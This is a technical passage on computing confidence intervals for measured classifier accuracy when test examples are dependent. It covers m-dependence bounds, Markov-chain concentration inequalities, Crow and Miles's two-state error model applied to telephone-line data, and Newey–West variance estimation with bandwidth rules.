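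The weakest of the four assumptions is that the autocovariances are summable, meaning that their absolute values have a finite sum. Mixing guarantees this if the mixing coefficients have a finite sum, but mixing alone does not. For example, if the probability that the lamp keeps a setting for more than h frames falls as 1/h^1.5, the sequence is still mixing, but the correlation falls as 1/√h and its sum grows without limit. When the autocovariances are summable, n × Var(p̂) approaches the long-run variance, so the standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

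Measured accuracy can fail to be approximately normal even when the autocorrelations are summable. Bradley's 2009 paper constructs a stationary sequence of +1s and −1s, each with probability 1/2, in which any five terms are independent. If +1 stands for a correct answer, the sequence describes a classifier with 50% accuracy, no autocorrelation at any lag and a variance inflation factor of 1. Yet the distribution of its measured accuracy does not approach a normal distribution as the test gets longer. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, still guarantees at least 95% coverage for an interval of ±4.47 true standard errors, whereas ±1.96 would be enough under normality.

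### At most m + 1 times the variance

Under m-dependence, an evaluator can bound the variance inflation factor without knowing the autocorrelations. If m = 3, the evaluator can split the examples into four groups, with examples 1, 5, 9, … in the first, examples 2, 6, 10, … in the second, and so on. Two members of the same group are at least four places apart, so the members of each group are independent. Each group has n/4 examples, so its number of correct answers has a standard deviation of √( n p(1 − p)/4 ).

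The groups may depend on each other in any way. But the standard deviation of a sum is never larger than the sum of the standard deviations, and the two are equal only if the parts are perfectly correlated. For general m there are m + 1 groups, so the standard deviation (SD) of the total number of correct answers satisfies

SD(total) ≤ (m + 1) × √( n p(1 − p)/(m + 1) ) = √( (m + 1) n p(1 − p) )

Squaring and dividing by n² gives

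Var(p̂) ≤ (m + 1) × p(1 − p)/n

The variance inflation factor is therefore at most m + 1. If n is not a multiple of m + 1, the groups have slightly different sizes, which only lowers the sum of standard deviations. The proof requires every indicator to have mean p, but the autocorrelations may change along the sequence.

Setting all m autocorrelations to 1 in the variance formula would give a looser limit of 2m + 1, which is 7 instead of 4 for m = 3. The smaller limit cannot be improved in general, because the test file in which someone copied every row is 1-dependent and its factor is exactly 2, the limit for m = 1.

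The bound is the same whether the dependence is weak or strong. If the autocorrelations at lags 1, 2 and 3 are all 0.05, the true factor is 1.3, and an interval based on the bound of 4 is about 75% too wide.

### Overlapping windows

Sliding windows are a case where part of the dependence follows from the design of the test. Let each window contain L readings and let a new window start every S readings. Two windows h places apart start hS readings apart, so they share L − hS readings if this number is positive. The largest lag at which they still share any is

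⌈L/S⌉ − 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With L = 500 and S = 125, an overlap of 75%, this gives 3. With S = 200, it gives ⌈2.5⌉ − 1 = 2, and windows two places apart share 100 readings.

In an idealised case, the correlation between two correctness indicators equals the share of readings that their windows have in common. At 75% overlap the autocorrelations are then 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, followed by zero, and the factor for a long sequence is

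1 + 2 × (0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 4

This equals the m + 1 bound. The overlap produces about four times as many windows as cutting the recording end to end, but each window counts a quarter as much, so the effective sample size does not change. The same happens whenever S = L/k for a whole number k, because there are k times as many windows and the factor is k.

A triangular pattern like this one arises exactly when each window's score is the average of independent contributions from its readings, but correctness is not an average. Suppose such an average is normally distributed, and the classifier is right whenever it exceeds a threshold, which happens half the time. If the averages for two windows have correlation r, then whether the classifier is right on one window and whether it is right on the other have correlation (2/π) × arcsin(r). The values 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 become 0.54, 0.33 and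 0.16, and the factor falls to 3.07, so four times as many windows increase the effective sample size by about 30%. In the activity data of Shi and colleagues, dense overlap also added some information, though far less than the number of windows would imply, and they reject a universal "divide by four" rule.

Dependence can also extend beyond the overlap, so the window design sets only a lower limit for m. For example, a classifier may misclassify someone with an unusual walk for minutes, even in windows that share no readings. If readings more than g places apart are independent, the last lag at which windows can be dependent is m = ⌈(L + g)/S⌉ − 1. At 50 readings per second, a disturbance lasting 30 seconds corresponds to g = 1,500. For L = 500 and S = 125, this raises m from 3 to 15 and the bound on the factor from 4 to 16.

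### Guarantees for a test of fixed length

A central limit theorem describes what happens as n grows, without specifying how close to normal measured accuracy is at n = 10,000. Concentration inequalities avoid this problem by bounding the probability of a large error for every n. For independent examples, Hoeffding's inequality is

P( |p̂ − p| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Janson (2002), in *Large deviations for sums of partly dependent random variables*, extends it to dependent variables by dividing them into groups whose members are independent. In the exponent, n becomes n divided by the number of groups needed. (Janson also allows fractional groups, which can lower this number.) Dealing the examples out as before shows that m + 1 groups are enough for an m-dependent sequence, so

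P( |p̂ − p| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp( −2nε²/(m + 1) )

*Hölder-type inequalities and their applications to concentration and correlation bounds* (2015) proves the underlying inequality in a different way. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives the half-width of a 95% interval:

ε = √( (m + 1) × ln 40/(2n) )

With m = 3 and n = 10,000, the half-width is 0.027, so at a measured accuracy of 0.90 the interval runs from 0.873 to 0.927. The normal approximation with the variance multiplied by 4 gives a half-width of 1.96 × 0.003 × 2 ≈ 0.012, or an interval from 0.888 to 0.912.

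Janson's interval is 2.3 times as wide for two reasons. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance of an indicator, 0.25, when the variance at 90% accuracy is 0.09, which makes the interval 1.67 times as wide. The exponential bound on the tails also replaces 1.96 with √(2 ln 40) = 2.72, which widens the interval by a further factor of 1.39. A second inequality in the same paper uses the actual variance and gives a half-width of about 0.021 at p = 0.9.

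For Markov chains, the corresponding quantity is the spectral gap. The transition matrix of a chain lists the probability of moving from each state to each other state. Its largest eigenvalue is 1. If λ is the largest absolute value among the others, the chain's memory of its starting state fades roughly as λʰ, and the absolute spectral gap is 1 − λ. The general form of Hoeffding's inequality for such chains comes from *Hoeffding's lemma for Markov Chains and its applications to statistical learning* (2018). Kachaiev (2026), in *A short operator proof of Hoeffding inequalities for Markov chains*, gives a shorter proof. For accuracy, the two-sided version is

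P( |p̂ − p| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp( −2nε² × (1 − λ)/(1 + λ) )

The multiplier of n is the same as in the effective sample size when ρₕ = ρʰ. Kachaiev shows that no larger multiplier would work for all chains, using a two-state chain that keeps its current state with probability λ and otherwise draws a new one. With λ = 0.8 and n = 10,000, the half-width is 0.041, compared with 0.018 under the normal approximation.

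*Concentration inequalities for Markov chains by Marton couplings and spectral methods* (Paulin, 2012) bounds the variance as well as the tails. For a reversible chain, which is statistically the same forwards and backwards, the variance inflation factor is at most 2 divided by the spectral gap. This bound is 10 in this example, close to the exact value of 9. Paulin's tail bound uses the actual variance and gives a half-width of about 0.035.

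These bounds can be very loose when the chain describes the surroundings of the test. In the earlier video with changing light, λ is 0.99, but the light has only a small effect on accuracy. The true variance inflation factor is 6.5, and the correct half-width is about 0.015. The Hoeffding-type bound must hold even if correctness is as persistent as the light, so it uses a factor of 199 and gives a half-width of 0.19.

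### Where m and the mixing time come from

The only unknown in Janson's inequality is m, the largest lag at which test examples can be dependent, so the evaluator has to supply it. If the evaluator assumes m = 3 but dependence extends to lag 15, the interval is half as wide as the inequality requires.

Estimated autocorrelations cannot show whether dependence is limited. With 10,000 examples, each estimate has a standard error of roughly 0.01. Suppose the true autocorrelation is 0.005 at short lags and shrinks by 0.1% with each further lag. No single estimate would be clearly different from zero, but together these autocorrelations raise the variance inflation factor to about 10. Bradley's sequence of +1s and −1s is a more extreme case, because it is dependent even though all its autocorrelations are exactly zero.

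Some methods estimate dependence from a single sequence. *Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process* (Khaleghi and Lugosi, 2021) gives an estimate of the sum of all α(h) that converges to the true value for any stationary ergodic sequence. Ergodic means, roughly, that averages over one long sequence converge to the averages over all possible sequences, which is not true with the camera mount. *Strongly Consistent Estimation of the Extended ℓ1-Sum of φ-Mixing Coefficients* (Yao, 2026) proves the same for a stricter coefficient, φ(h), which compares P(B given A) with P(B) and so is sensitive to what follows rare events. Neither result gives a sequence length at which the estimate is reliable for every such process, so neither produces a guaranteed interval from 10,000 examples.

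Markov chains allow a stronger result. The mixing time is the number of steps after which the probability of any set of states is within 1/4 of its long-run value, wherever the chain started. *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path* (Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári, 2015) gives the first confidence interval for the mixing time that requires only one observed path and no known parameters of the chain. The chain must be reversible and have finitely many states. The interval is built around 1/(1 − λ), and its width shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

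An evaluator could combine this method with a concentration inequality. Kachaiev points out that the Hoeffding-type bound stays valid if λ is replaced with any larger number below 1, so the evaluator can use an upper confidence limit for λ. If that limit falls below λ at most 2.5% of the time and the evaluator calculates the accuracy interval at the 97.5% level, the combined procedure has at least 95% coverage.

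Rare errors make λ hard to estimate. In an expanded version of the paper under the same title, Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues (2017) prove that even with two states, the path length needed to estimate the spectral gap is at least on the order of 1 divided by the probability of the rarer state. For a classifier with 99.9% accuracy and a test of up to 250 examples, the theorem implies that for any estimation method, there is a chain for which the estimated gap is wrong by at least 1/8 with a probability of at least 3/8. A test this short will often contain no errors, and then it gives no information about how long errors last.

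The method also requires the evaluator to observe the chain's state. In the video with changing light, the correctness indicators are not a Markov chain by themselves, because the probability of an error depends on the light as well as on the previous outcome. If the evaluator records only the indicators and treats them as a two-state chain, the estimate of λ will be close to their lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.0275 instead of the correct value, 0.99. A longer video would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

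## How is the interval computed if errors follow a two-state Markov chain?

In a two-state Markov chain, the probability of an error depends only on whether the classifier was right on the previous example. If errors follow this model, the error rate and the probability of an error immediately after another error determine the interval. The model is wrong for a video in which changing light causes the errors.

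### The model

*The Distribution of the Number of Successes in a Sequence of Dependent Trials* (Gabriel, 1959) and *Statistical inference in Bernoulli trials with dependence* (Klotz, 1973) derived the main properties of this chain. *A Point on Discrete Versus Continuous State-Space Markov Chains* (Muia and Longla, 2024) reports its later use in research on metal alloys, telecommunications and language.

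The formulas are simplest when they count errors, so p here is the error rate, 0.1 in the running example, instead of the accuracy. The second parameter, λ, is the probability of an error right after an error. Together, p and λ determine the probability of an error after a correct answer, because bursts of errors in a stationary sequence must start as often as they end. A burst ends at any given place with probability p(1 − λ), so the probability of an error after a correct answer is p(1 − λ)/(1 − p).

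Two neighbouring examples are both errors with probability pλ, which makes their covariance pλ − p². Dividing by the variance, p(1 − p), gives the lag-1 autocorrelation:

ρ = (λ − p)/(1 − p)

Errors are independent if λ = p and cluster if λ is larger. Muia and Longla also derive the probability of an error h places after an error. It is p + (1 − p)ρʰ, which is why the autocorrelations of this chain fade as ρʰ. (The eigenvalue that the bounds for Markov chains call λ is ρ in this notation.)

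The running example has p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.8, so λ = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. Each error is the last of its burst with probability 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. The 1,000 errors therefore fall in about 180 bursts, with an average length of 1/0.18 = 5.6 errors. Of these bursts, 18% are a single error and 17% have ten or more. If the errors were independent, there would be about 900 bursts, 90% of them single errors.

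The exact variance of the number of errors, S, is

Var(S) = p(1 − p) × [ n(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) − 2ρ(1 − ρⁿ)/(1 − ρ)² ]

In a long test the second term is negligible, which leaves the binomial variance times (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). The accuracy interval in the running example therefore stays at 0.882 to 0.918.

### Three ways to estimate λ

The simplest estimate is the share of errors that another error follows. If a sequence has s errors and r adjacent pairs of errors, it is

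λ* = r/(s − s/n)

A burst of three errors contains two adjacent pairs. The small correction s/n accounts for the chance that the last example is an error, since no example follows it.

Klotz's estimate uses the likelihood, the probability of the whole observed sequence for given values of p and λ. According to Devore (1976), in *A Note on the Estimation of Parameters in a Bernoulli Model with Dependence*, Klotz could not solve the equations for the p and λ that maximise it, and proposed an ad hoc procedure instead. The procedure sets p to the observed error rate, s/n, and then finds the λ that makes the sequence most probable, which only requires solving a quadratic equation.

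Devore drops the first factor of the likelihood, the probability of the first outcome, and maximises the rest, which gives an explicit solution. Assoudou and Essebbar give similar formulas for a chain whose first state is given. They estimate a, the probability of an error after a correct answer, and b, the probability of a correct answer after an error, by the corresponding observed proportions. The estimated error rate is a/(a + b). Devore also found that Klotz's original equations have an explicit solution after all.

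The choice of estimator makes little difference in a long test. Muia and Longla cite a 1978 result by Lindqvist that the maximum likelihood estimates become equivalent to the observed error rate and lag-1 correlation as the sequence grows, even under some non-Markovian dependence. This result applies only to the estimates, and the interval still requires the autocorrelations at longer lags to follow ρʰ.

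The standard error of the estimated λ is about √( λ(1 − λ)/s ), where s is the number of errors, the same as for s independent trials. For a given λ it depends only on s, which is why Crow and Miles, two US government telecommunications researchers, plan tests by the number of errors to collect. With 1,000 errors and λ = 0.82, the standard error is 0.012, so a 95% interval for λ runs from 0.796 to 0.844. The margins for accuracy at these two endpoints are ±1.6 and ±1.9 percentage points, compared with ±1.76 in the running example.

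Hsu and colleagues use the same property in their intervals for the long-run probabilities of a chain's states. The precision of the estimated transition probabilities out of a state depends on how many times the chain visits that state, not on the unknown mixing time.

### 38 errors on a telephone line

In *Confidence Limits for Digital Error Rates from Dependent Transmissions*, Crow and Miles (1977) work through an example with data from IBM Germany and the German postal administration. The first 20,000 characters sent over a telephone line contained 38 errors, with 13 pairs of adjacent errors. Independent errors would have produced 0.07 such pairs on average.

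The error rate is 38/20,000 = 0.0019. Klotz's method gives λ = 0.3421, and so do the simple estimate and Devore's approach to four decimal places. The remaining steps are

ρ = (0.3421 − 0.0019)/(1 − 0.0019) = 0.341

width factor = √( 1.341/0.659 ) = 1.426

The variance inflation factor is the square of the last number, 2.03, so the 20,000 transmissions are worth about 9,800 independent ones.

With so few errors, a symmetric interval around 0.0019 would fit poorly. Crow and Miles start from limits based on the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events. If a test produces 38 such events, the 90% limits for the expected number are about 28.5 and 49.6. After a small adjustment to the divisor, this gives error rates of 0.00142 and 0.00248. Then they multiply the distance from 0.0019 to each limit by the width factor:

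upper limit = 0.00190 + 1.426 × 0.00058 = 0.00273

lower limit = 0.00190 − 1.426 × 0.00048 = 0.00122

Expressed as accuracy, the interval widens from 99.75–99.86% to 99.73–99.88%. Crow and Miles also compute four other approximations: a normal one, two that correct it for skewness and related features (Edgeworth expansions), and one from a flexible family of curves (the Pearson system). Their lower limits for the error rate are between 0.00125 and 0.00128, and their upper limits are between 0.00275 and 0.00280.

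All five intervals treat the estimate of λ as exact, but it is uncertain because it is based on 38 errors. The 90% interval for λ runs from 0.23 to 0.48, which corresponds to width factors from 1.26 to 1.67.

Crow and Miles therefore add a joint 90% region, which contains the pairs of λ and p that are compatible with both estimates. The estimates vary together because a sample with unusually long bursts also tends to have more errors. For each λ, a quadratic equation gives the lowest and highest p in the region. At λ = 0.30, for example, p runs from 0.00114 to 0.00278. Over the whole region, λ runs from 0.18 to 0.52 and p from 0.00114 to 0.00365. The lowest and highest of these p values are conservative 90% limits that do not depend on a single estimate of λ.

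Crow and Miles's limits are wider than they intended because their equation contains an error. Klotz's variances and covariance for the two estimates lead to a factor of 1 − 2p + λp, where Crow and Miles have 1 − 2p + λ. As a result, the region they draw has a confidence level of roughly 95% instead of 90%. With the correct factor, the 90% region covers error rates from about 0.00121 to 0.00325. Its upper limit is still well above the simple interval's 0.00273.

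### Testing for independence and for longer memory

A runs test checks whether the errors are independent in the first place. A run is an unbroken stretch of errors or of correct answers, so clustering lowers the number of runs. If N₀ correct answers and N₁ errors occur in random order, the number of runs has

mean = 2N₀N₁/n + 1

variance = 2N₀N₁(2N₀N₁ − n) / ( n²(n − 1) )

where n = N₀ + N₁. The test rejects independence at the 1% level if the number of runs is more than 2.326 standard deviations below the mean. According to Muia and Longla, Klotz showed that for this chain the runs test is the most powerful of all unbiased tests of independence.

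The telephone data have 38 − 13 = 25 bursts of errors. Crow and Miles take the first transmission as correct, and the last was correct too, so there are 26 stretches of correct transmissions and 51 runs in total. Under independence, the expected number of runs would be 76.9, with a standard deviation of 0.53. The normal approximation is crude because there can be at most 77 runs, but the observed count is about 26 below the mean, so the errors are clearly not independent.

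Rejecting independence does not establish the Markov chain. In a first-order chain, only the last outcome affects the next one; in a second-order chain, the last two do. Crow and Miles test this by counting all patterns of three successive transmissions. Their counts, arranged by the first two outcomes, are:

| Two preceding transmissions | Occurrences | Followed by an error | Expected in a first-order chain |
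|---|---|---|---|
| error, error | 13 | 5 | 4.4 |
| correct, error | 25 | 8 | 8.6 |
| error, correct | 25 | 2 | 0.03 |
| correct, correct | 19,935 | 23 | 25.0 |

The expected numbers are calculated as if the first of the two outcomes had no effect. For example, 25 of the 19,960 correct transmissions preceded an error, so 25 × 25/19,960 = 0.03 errors should follow the pattern "error, correct".

Three statistics summarise the gap between the observed counts, O, and the expected counts, E, over all eight patterns of three:

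- Pearson's X² = Σ (O − E)²/E
- the likelihood ratio G² = 2 Σ O ln(O/E)
- the Freeman–Tukey statistic FT² = Σ ( √O + √(O + 1) − √(4E + 1) )²

In a long sequence from a first-order chain, X², G² and FT² each exceed 5.99 about 5% of the time and 10.6 about 0.5% of the time. For the telephone data, X² is 124.2, G² is 13.2 and FT² is 4.8. The first two clearly reject the first-order chain, but FT² rejects it only at the 10% level. Crow and Miles consider FT² possibly the most reliable of the three when expected counts are small.

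The two cases of an error, a correct transmission and another error account for 124.1 of the 124.2 in X². The usual thresholds are unreliable when the expected count is only 0.03, but a Poisson calculation for this pattern gives a probability of 0.0005 for two or more cases. Even allowing for the choice of the most extreme pattern out of eight, this is good evidence against the first-order chain. A burst on this line can evidently continue past a single correct character, whereas in a first-order chain one correct character ends it completely.

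The second-order chain passes the corresponding test against a third-order one. All three statistics are between 5.6 and 6.7, below the 10% threshold of 7.78.

### Does the wrong order matter for the interval?

Crow and Miles keep the first-order interval anyway. They argue that every model is an approximation, and that one parameter for dependence is much better than none and does no appreciable harm if the errors are independent. They also expect the step from a first-order to a second-order chain to change the limits less than the step from independence to a first-order chain. They add that more complicated formulas would be impractical and that the data contain too little information to estimate more parameters.

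The claim about independent errors is correct. With 38 independent errors in 20,000 transmissions, there is a 93% chance that no two are adjacent. In that case, the estimate of λ is 0, ρ is −0.002, and the interval hardly changes.

Their counts can also be used to check the claim about the second-order chain. Taking the observed shares in the table as transition probabilities and adding up the resulting autocorrelations gives a variance inflation factor of 2.37, compared with 2.03 for the first-order chain. The width factor rises from 1.43 to 1.54, and the 90% limits become 0.00117 and 0.00279. Ignoring dependence would make the interval 30% too narrow by the first-order estimate, and stopping at first order makes it 7% too narrow by the second-order estimate, so Crow and Miles are right on these data.

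They are also right that there is little data. The extra widening depends on only two cases of "error, correct, error". With one more case, the width factor would be about 1.59, and with one fewer, about 1.49. But the argument about complicated formulas is no longer as persuasive as it was in 1977, because a computer can now add up the autocorrelations of any fitted chain.

The comparison covers only memory of two transmissions, though, and a larger problem is that the error rate in these data varied over time. The next 20,000 transmissions contained no errors, and the 20,000 after those contained 14. The error rate over all 60,000 was 0.00087, which is below the lower limits of both the first-order and second-order intervals computed from the first 20,000. This matters if the target is the line's error rate over a longer period. Crow and Miles's test for changes of regime rejects a constant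 error rate, and they suspect that changing conditions are the most common violation of the model in practice.

### Coverage when λ is an estimate

If λ were known, the distribution of the number of errors could be computed exactly with an algorithm that Ladd published in 1975 and that Crow and Miles describe. The algorithm processes one example at a time. For every possible error count so far, it keeps two probabilities, one for sequences that end in an error and one for sequences that end in a correct answer, and it updates both at each step with the transition probabilities. The 90% limits for p are the values at which the observed count, or a more extreme one, has a probability of 5%.

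The method took about 25 seconds for 150 trials on the computer Crow and Miles used, so they considered it impractical for long tests. Computing time is no longer an obstacle, but the limits are exact only when computed with the true λ. Crow and Miles illustrate the sensitivity with 5 errors in 50 trials. If λ is 0.3, Ladd's 90% limits are 0.029 and 0.210. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate λ from the same 5 errors. If none of them are adjacent, the estimate is 0 and the limits are 0.042 and 0.180. If there are three adjacent pairs, the estimate is 0.6 and the limits are 0 and 0.264. Both outcomes are plausible when the true λ is 0.3, and their limits differ from each other much more than most of the approximations differ from the exact limits.

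An interval that is sometimes too short and sometimes too long could still have the right coverage on average. To measure coverage, Crow and Miles simulated chains with λ = 0.3 or 0.8, error rates from 0.0003 to 0.5 and lengths from 50 to 1,000, usually with 1,000 sequences per setting. They computed all five approximate intervals for each sequence that had at least one error.

In the simulations, the estimates of λ were too low on average. When the true value was 0.8, Klotz's estimate averaged 0.78 with 25 expected errors, 0.69 with 10 and 0.64 with 3. When the true value was 0.3, the averages were 0.29, 0.27 and 0.22. The simple estimate has almost the same bias. A sequence with one error always gives an estimate of 0, and it counts as much in the average as a sequence with a burst of twenty errors.

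An estimate that is too low makes the interval too narrow. For λ = 0.3, all five intervals reached their nominal coverage once the expected number of errors exceeded about 3. For λ = 0.8, coverage was below 90% in 27 of the 40 combinations of setting and method, but below 83% in only 7. The stretched Poisson interval from the telephone example did best, missing the target in only two settings.

Crow and Miles then corrected the estimate of λ upwards, by an amount that depends on the number of errors, and reran some of the simulations on the same sequences. In each cell below, the first figure is for Klotz's estimate and the second is for the corrected one.

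| True λ | Error rate | Length | Average estimate of λ | Coverage, stretched Poisson | Coverage, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.27 → 0.30 | 91% → 91% | 92% → 92% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 50 | 0.75 → 0.81 | 88% → 92% | 86% → 90% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.68 → 0.75 | 84% → 91% | 84% → 86% |
| 0.8 | 0.003 | 1,000 | 0.65 → 0.72 | 100% → 100% | 87% → 90% |
| 0.8 | 0.0003 | 1,000 | 0.56 → 0.63 | 100% → 100% | 41% → 67% |

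The last two rows need care because they leave out sequences without errors. At an error rate of 0.003, 582 of 1,000 sequences had no errors, even though a sequence has three on average. In the last row, only 111 of 2,000 sequences had any errors. Each of those had an observed error rate of at least 0.001, more than three times the true value, so their coverage does not describe the procedure as a whole.

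The methods appeared in journals in 1979. Crow (1979) derives them in *Approximate confidence intervals for a proportion from Markov dependent trials*, and Crow and Miles (1979) test them by simulation in *Validation of estimators of a proportion from Markov dependent trials*, with the same conclusion that the less biased estimate tends to raise coverage. Miao and Gastwirth (2004) returned to the subject in *The effect of dependence on confidence intervals for a population proportion*.

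In these simulations, coverage is poor when there are few bursts, even if there are many errors. With λ = 0.8, 25 errors form only about five bursts. The telephone data have 25 bursts and an estimated λ close to 0.3, where the intervals performed well. The running example has about 180 bursts, far more than any simulated setting with λ = 0.8. If the bias keeps shrinking roughly in inverse proportion to the number of errors, as it does in the simulations, it would be below 0.001 with 1,000 errors and would have no visible effect on the interval.

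## How is the variance estimated without a model of the errors?

An evaluator can estimate the long-run variance from the autocovariances of the correctness indicators, without assuming that errors follow a two-state Markov chain. Dividing the result by n gives the variance of measured accuracy. Econometricians call this kind of long-run variance estimator heteroskedasticity and autocorrelation consistent (HAC). It assumes that dependence weakens as examples get farther apart, but not that it follows any particular pattern.

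### Weights that keep the variance positive

Let dₜ = Cₜ − p̂ be the deviation of each indicator from measured accuracy. The estimated autocovariance at lag h is

gₕ = (1/n) × [ d₁d₁₊ₕ + d₂d₂₊ₕ + … + dₙ₋ₕdₙ ]

and g₀ is simply p̂(1 − p̂). Adding up g₀ and twice every other gₕ would give a long-run variance of zero for any data, because the deviations add up to zero.

Scandurra and colleagues give a formula for the effective sample size that mistakenly sums the estimated autocorrelations over every lag. With their definitions, the denominator always equals 1/n, so the effective sample size would be n² for any data. Their software apparently does something else, since it needed 225 samples of independent noise to reach a precision for which the printed formula would have required fewer than 20.

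Stopping the sum at some lag K avoids the zero estimate but can give a negative one, which is impossible for a variance. In the ten-frame sequence 1 1 1 1 0 0 1 1 1 1, the estimated autocorrelations at lags 1 to 4 are 0.35, −0.30, −0.325 and −0.35. With K = 4, the estimated variance inflation factor is 1 + 2 × (−0.625) = −0.25.

Newey and West (1987), in *A Simple, Positive Semi-Definite, Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Consistent Covariance Matrix*, solved this problem by giving distant lags less weight:

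V = g₀ + 2 Σ (1 − h/(K + 1)) gₕ, with h running from 1 to K

For K = 4, the Bartlett weights are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. With these weights, the factor for the ten frames is 0.8 instead of −0.25.

V cannot be negative because it is a sum of squares divided by n(K + 1). To get each square, we add up the deviations inside a window of K + 1 places and square the sum. The window moves one place at a time along the sequence, from the position where it holds only the first example to the position where it holds only the last. Two deviations h places apart share K + 1 − h windows, so after the division their product has a weight of 1 − h/(K + 1), which is the Bartlett weight. (Windows that do not overlap lead to the related method of batch means.) V is zero only if every deviation is zero, which means the classifier got everything right or everything wrong.

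### From a 0/1 vector to an interval

For one uninterrupted sequence, the whole calculation takes six steps:

1. Calculate p̂, the average of the indicators, and subtract it from each of them.
2. Choose K, the number of lags.
3. Calculate g₀, g₁, …, g_K, dividing by n at every lag.
4. Combine them into V with the Bartlett weights.
5. Calculate the standard error, √(V/n), the variance inflation factor, V/g₀, and the effective sample size, n × g₀/V.
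6. Multiply the standard error by 1.96, or by a slightly larger critical value, and add and subtract the result from p̂.

Skipping the subtraction in step 1 makes the estimate far too large. At 90% accuracy, the average product of two uncentred indicators is about 0.81 even if they are independent, and the weights on all lags, counted in both directions, add up to K + 1. With K = 11, skipping the subtraction would add 12 × 0.81 ≈ 9.7 to the long-run variance, whose true value in the running example is 0.81.

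Dividing by n − h instead of n in step 3 looks harmless, but the sum-of-squares argument then no longer applies.

### How many lags?

The bandwidth sets how many lags the estimator uses, but software packages define it differently. In SAS's *The AUTOREG Procedure*, for example, the weights are 1 − h/b, so the bandwidth b corresponds to K + 1.

A small K makes V too low on average when the autocorrelations are positive, because the estimator drops some of them and shrinks the rest. The Bartlett weights are the weights 1 − h/n from the exact variance formula with n replaced by K + 1. The expected estimate is therefore the inflation factor for a test with only K + 1 examples, apart from a small effect of centring.

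A common rule is K = ⌊4(n/100)^(2/9)⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For n = 10,000 it gives K = 11. In the running example, with ρ = 0.8, the expected factor is

9 − 2 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.8¹²)/(12 × 0.2²) = 5.9

instead of 9. The standard error is then about 0.0073 instead of 0.009, and the nominal 95% interval has a coverage of about 89%. That is far better than the 49% of the naive interval, but the error rate is still more than double the nominal 5%.

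A large K makes V noisy because each extra lag adds another estimate's error. For normally distributed data, the standard deviation of V relative to its true value is about √(4(K + 1)/(3n)). With n = 10,000, this is 4% for K = 11, 13% for K = 130 and 37% for K = 1,000. Correctness indicators add noise that depends little on K, because a few long bursts of errors account for much of the variance. In the running example, this raises the 13% to about 18%.

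Andrews (1991), in *Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Consistent Covariance Matrix Estimation*, derived the bandwidth that minimises the mean squared error of the variance estimate, which is its squared bias plus its variance. The relative bias is roughly −s/(K + 1), where

s = 2 Σ hρₕ / (1 + 2 Σ ρₕ)

measures how slowly the autocorrelations fade. Squaring the bias and adding the variance gives s²/(K + 1)² + 4(K + 1)/(3n), which is smallest at

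K + 1 = (1.5 × s² × n)^(1/3) = 1.1447 × (s²n)^(1/3)

When ρₕ = ρʰ, s is 2ρ/(1 − ρ²). For ρ = 0.8 this is 4.44, and the best K + 1 is about 67. The expected inflation factor is then 8.4.

The value of s is still unknown. Andrews's method, as SAS and EViews' *User's Guide* describe it, fits a first-order autoregressive model and calculates s from the estimated lag-1 autocorrelation. Newey and West's *Automatic Lag Selection in Covariance Matrix Estimation* (1994) instead calculates s from the sample autocovariances up to a preliminary lag. In SAS, this lag is 12(n/100)^(2/9) by default, or 33 for the running example. The common rule replaces the 12 with 4 and uses the result as the final K, without measuring how slowly the autocorrelations fade.

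The bandwidth with the smallest mean squared error is not the best one for a confidence interval, because bias lowers coverage more than noise of the same size does. Lazarus, Lewis and colleagues (2018), in *HAR Inference*, therefore minimise a different loss. It combines the excess of false rejections over the nominal 5% with the loss of power, meaning the ability to detect a real difference. They square both and give the excess rejections nine times the weight. For a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.7, the result is

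K = 1.3 × √n

and they recommend this as a general rule. (At 0.8 the multiplier would be 1.66, and at 0.9 it would be 2.42.) For n = 10,000, K is 130 and the expected factor in the running example is about 8.7. Centring lowers this slightly, to 8.6, because it makes every autocovariance too small by about the variance of p̂.

The table compares these rules on the running example and on the earlier video with slowly changing light, where the autocorrelation is weak but lasts for hundreds of frames. Both sequences have 10,000 examples. The coverage figures account for the bias from the weights but not for noise or centring.

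| Rule | Lags used, running example | Expected factor (true: 9) | Coverage | Lags used, changing light | Expected factor (true: 6.5) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4(n/100)^(2/9) | 11 | 5.9 | 89% | 11 | 1.3 | 62% |
| 0.75 n^(1/3) | 17 | 6.8 | 91% | 17 | 1.4 | 64% |
| Andrews | 66 | 8.4 | 94% | 3 | 1.1 | 57% |
| Newey and West (1994) | 66 | 8.4 | 94% | 112 | 3.2 | 83% |
| 1.3 √n | 130 | 8.7 | 95% | 130 | 3.4 | 85% |

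The second rule, which Lazarus and colleagues call the textbook choice, is Andrews's formula with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.25.

Andrews's method does very well on the running example but worst of all on the video, where it is no better than the simple lag-1 correction. This is because it infers the whole pattern of dependence from the correlation between neighbours. Newey and West's method uses 33 lags to choose how many to include, which is enough to show that the correlation persists, but the 112 lags it chooses are still too few.

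An evaluator can look for this problem by increasing K and checking whether the estimate keeps rising. In the video, the expected factor rises from 1.3 at K = 11 to 3.4 at K = 130 and about 5.1 at K = 500. But at K = 500 the relative noise is at least 26%, so a single video would show the rise only roughly.

### Prewhitening

Another way to reduce the bias is to remove most of the autocorrelation before estimating the variance. Andrews and Monahan proposed this in 1992 under the name prewhitening, after "white noise", a series without autocorrelation. For a single sequence, the evaluator estimates the lag-1 autocorrelation, a, and calculates the residuals

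wₜ = dₜ − a × dₜ₋₁

Next comes a Bartlett estimate V_w for the residuals, which needs few lags if they are almost uncorrelated. The last step, recolouring, undoes the transformation:

V = V_w / (1 − a)²

This works because the sum of the residuals is (1 − a) times the sum of the deviations, apart from terms at the two ends of the sequence.

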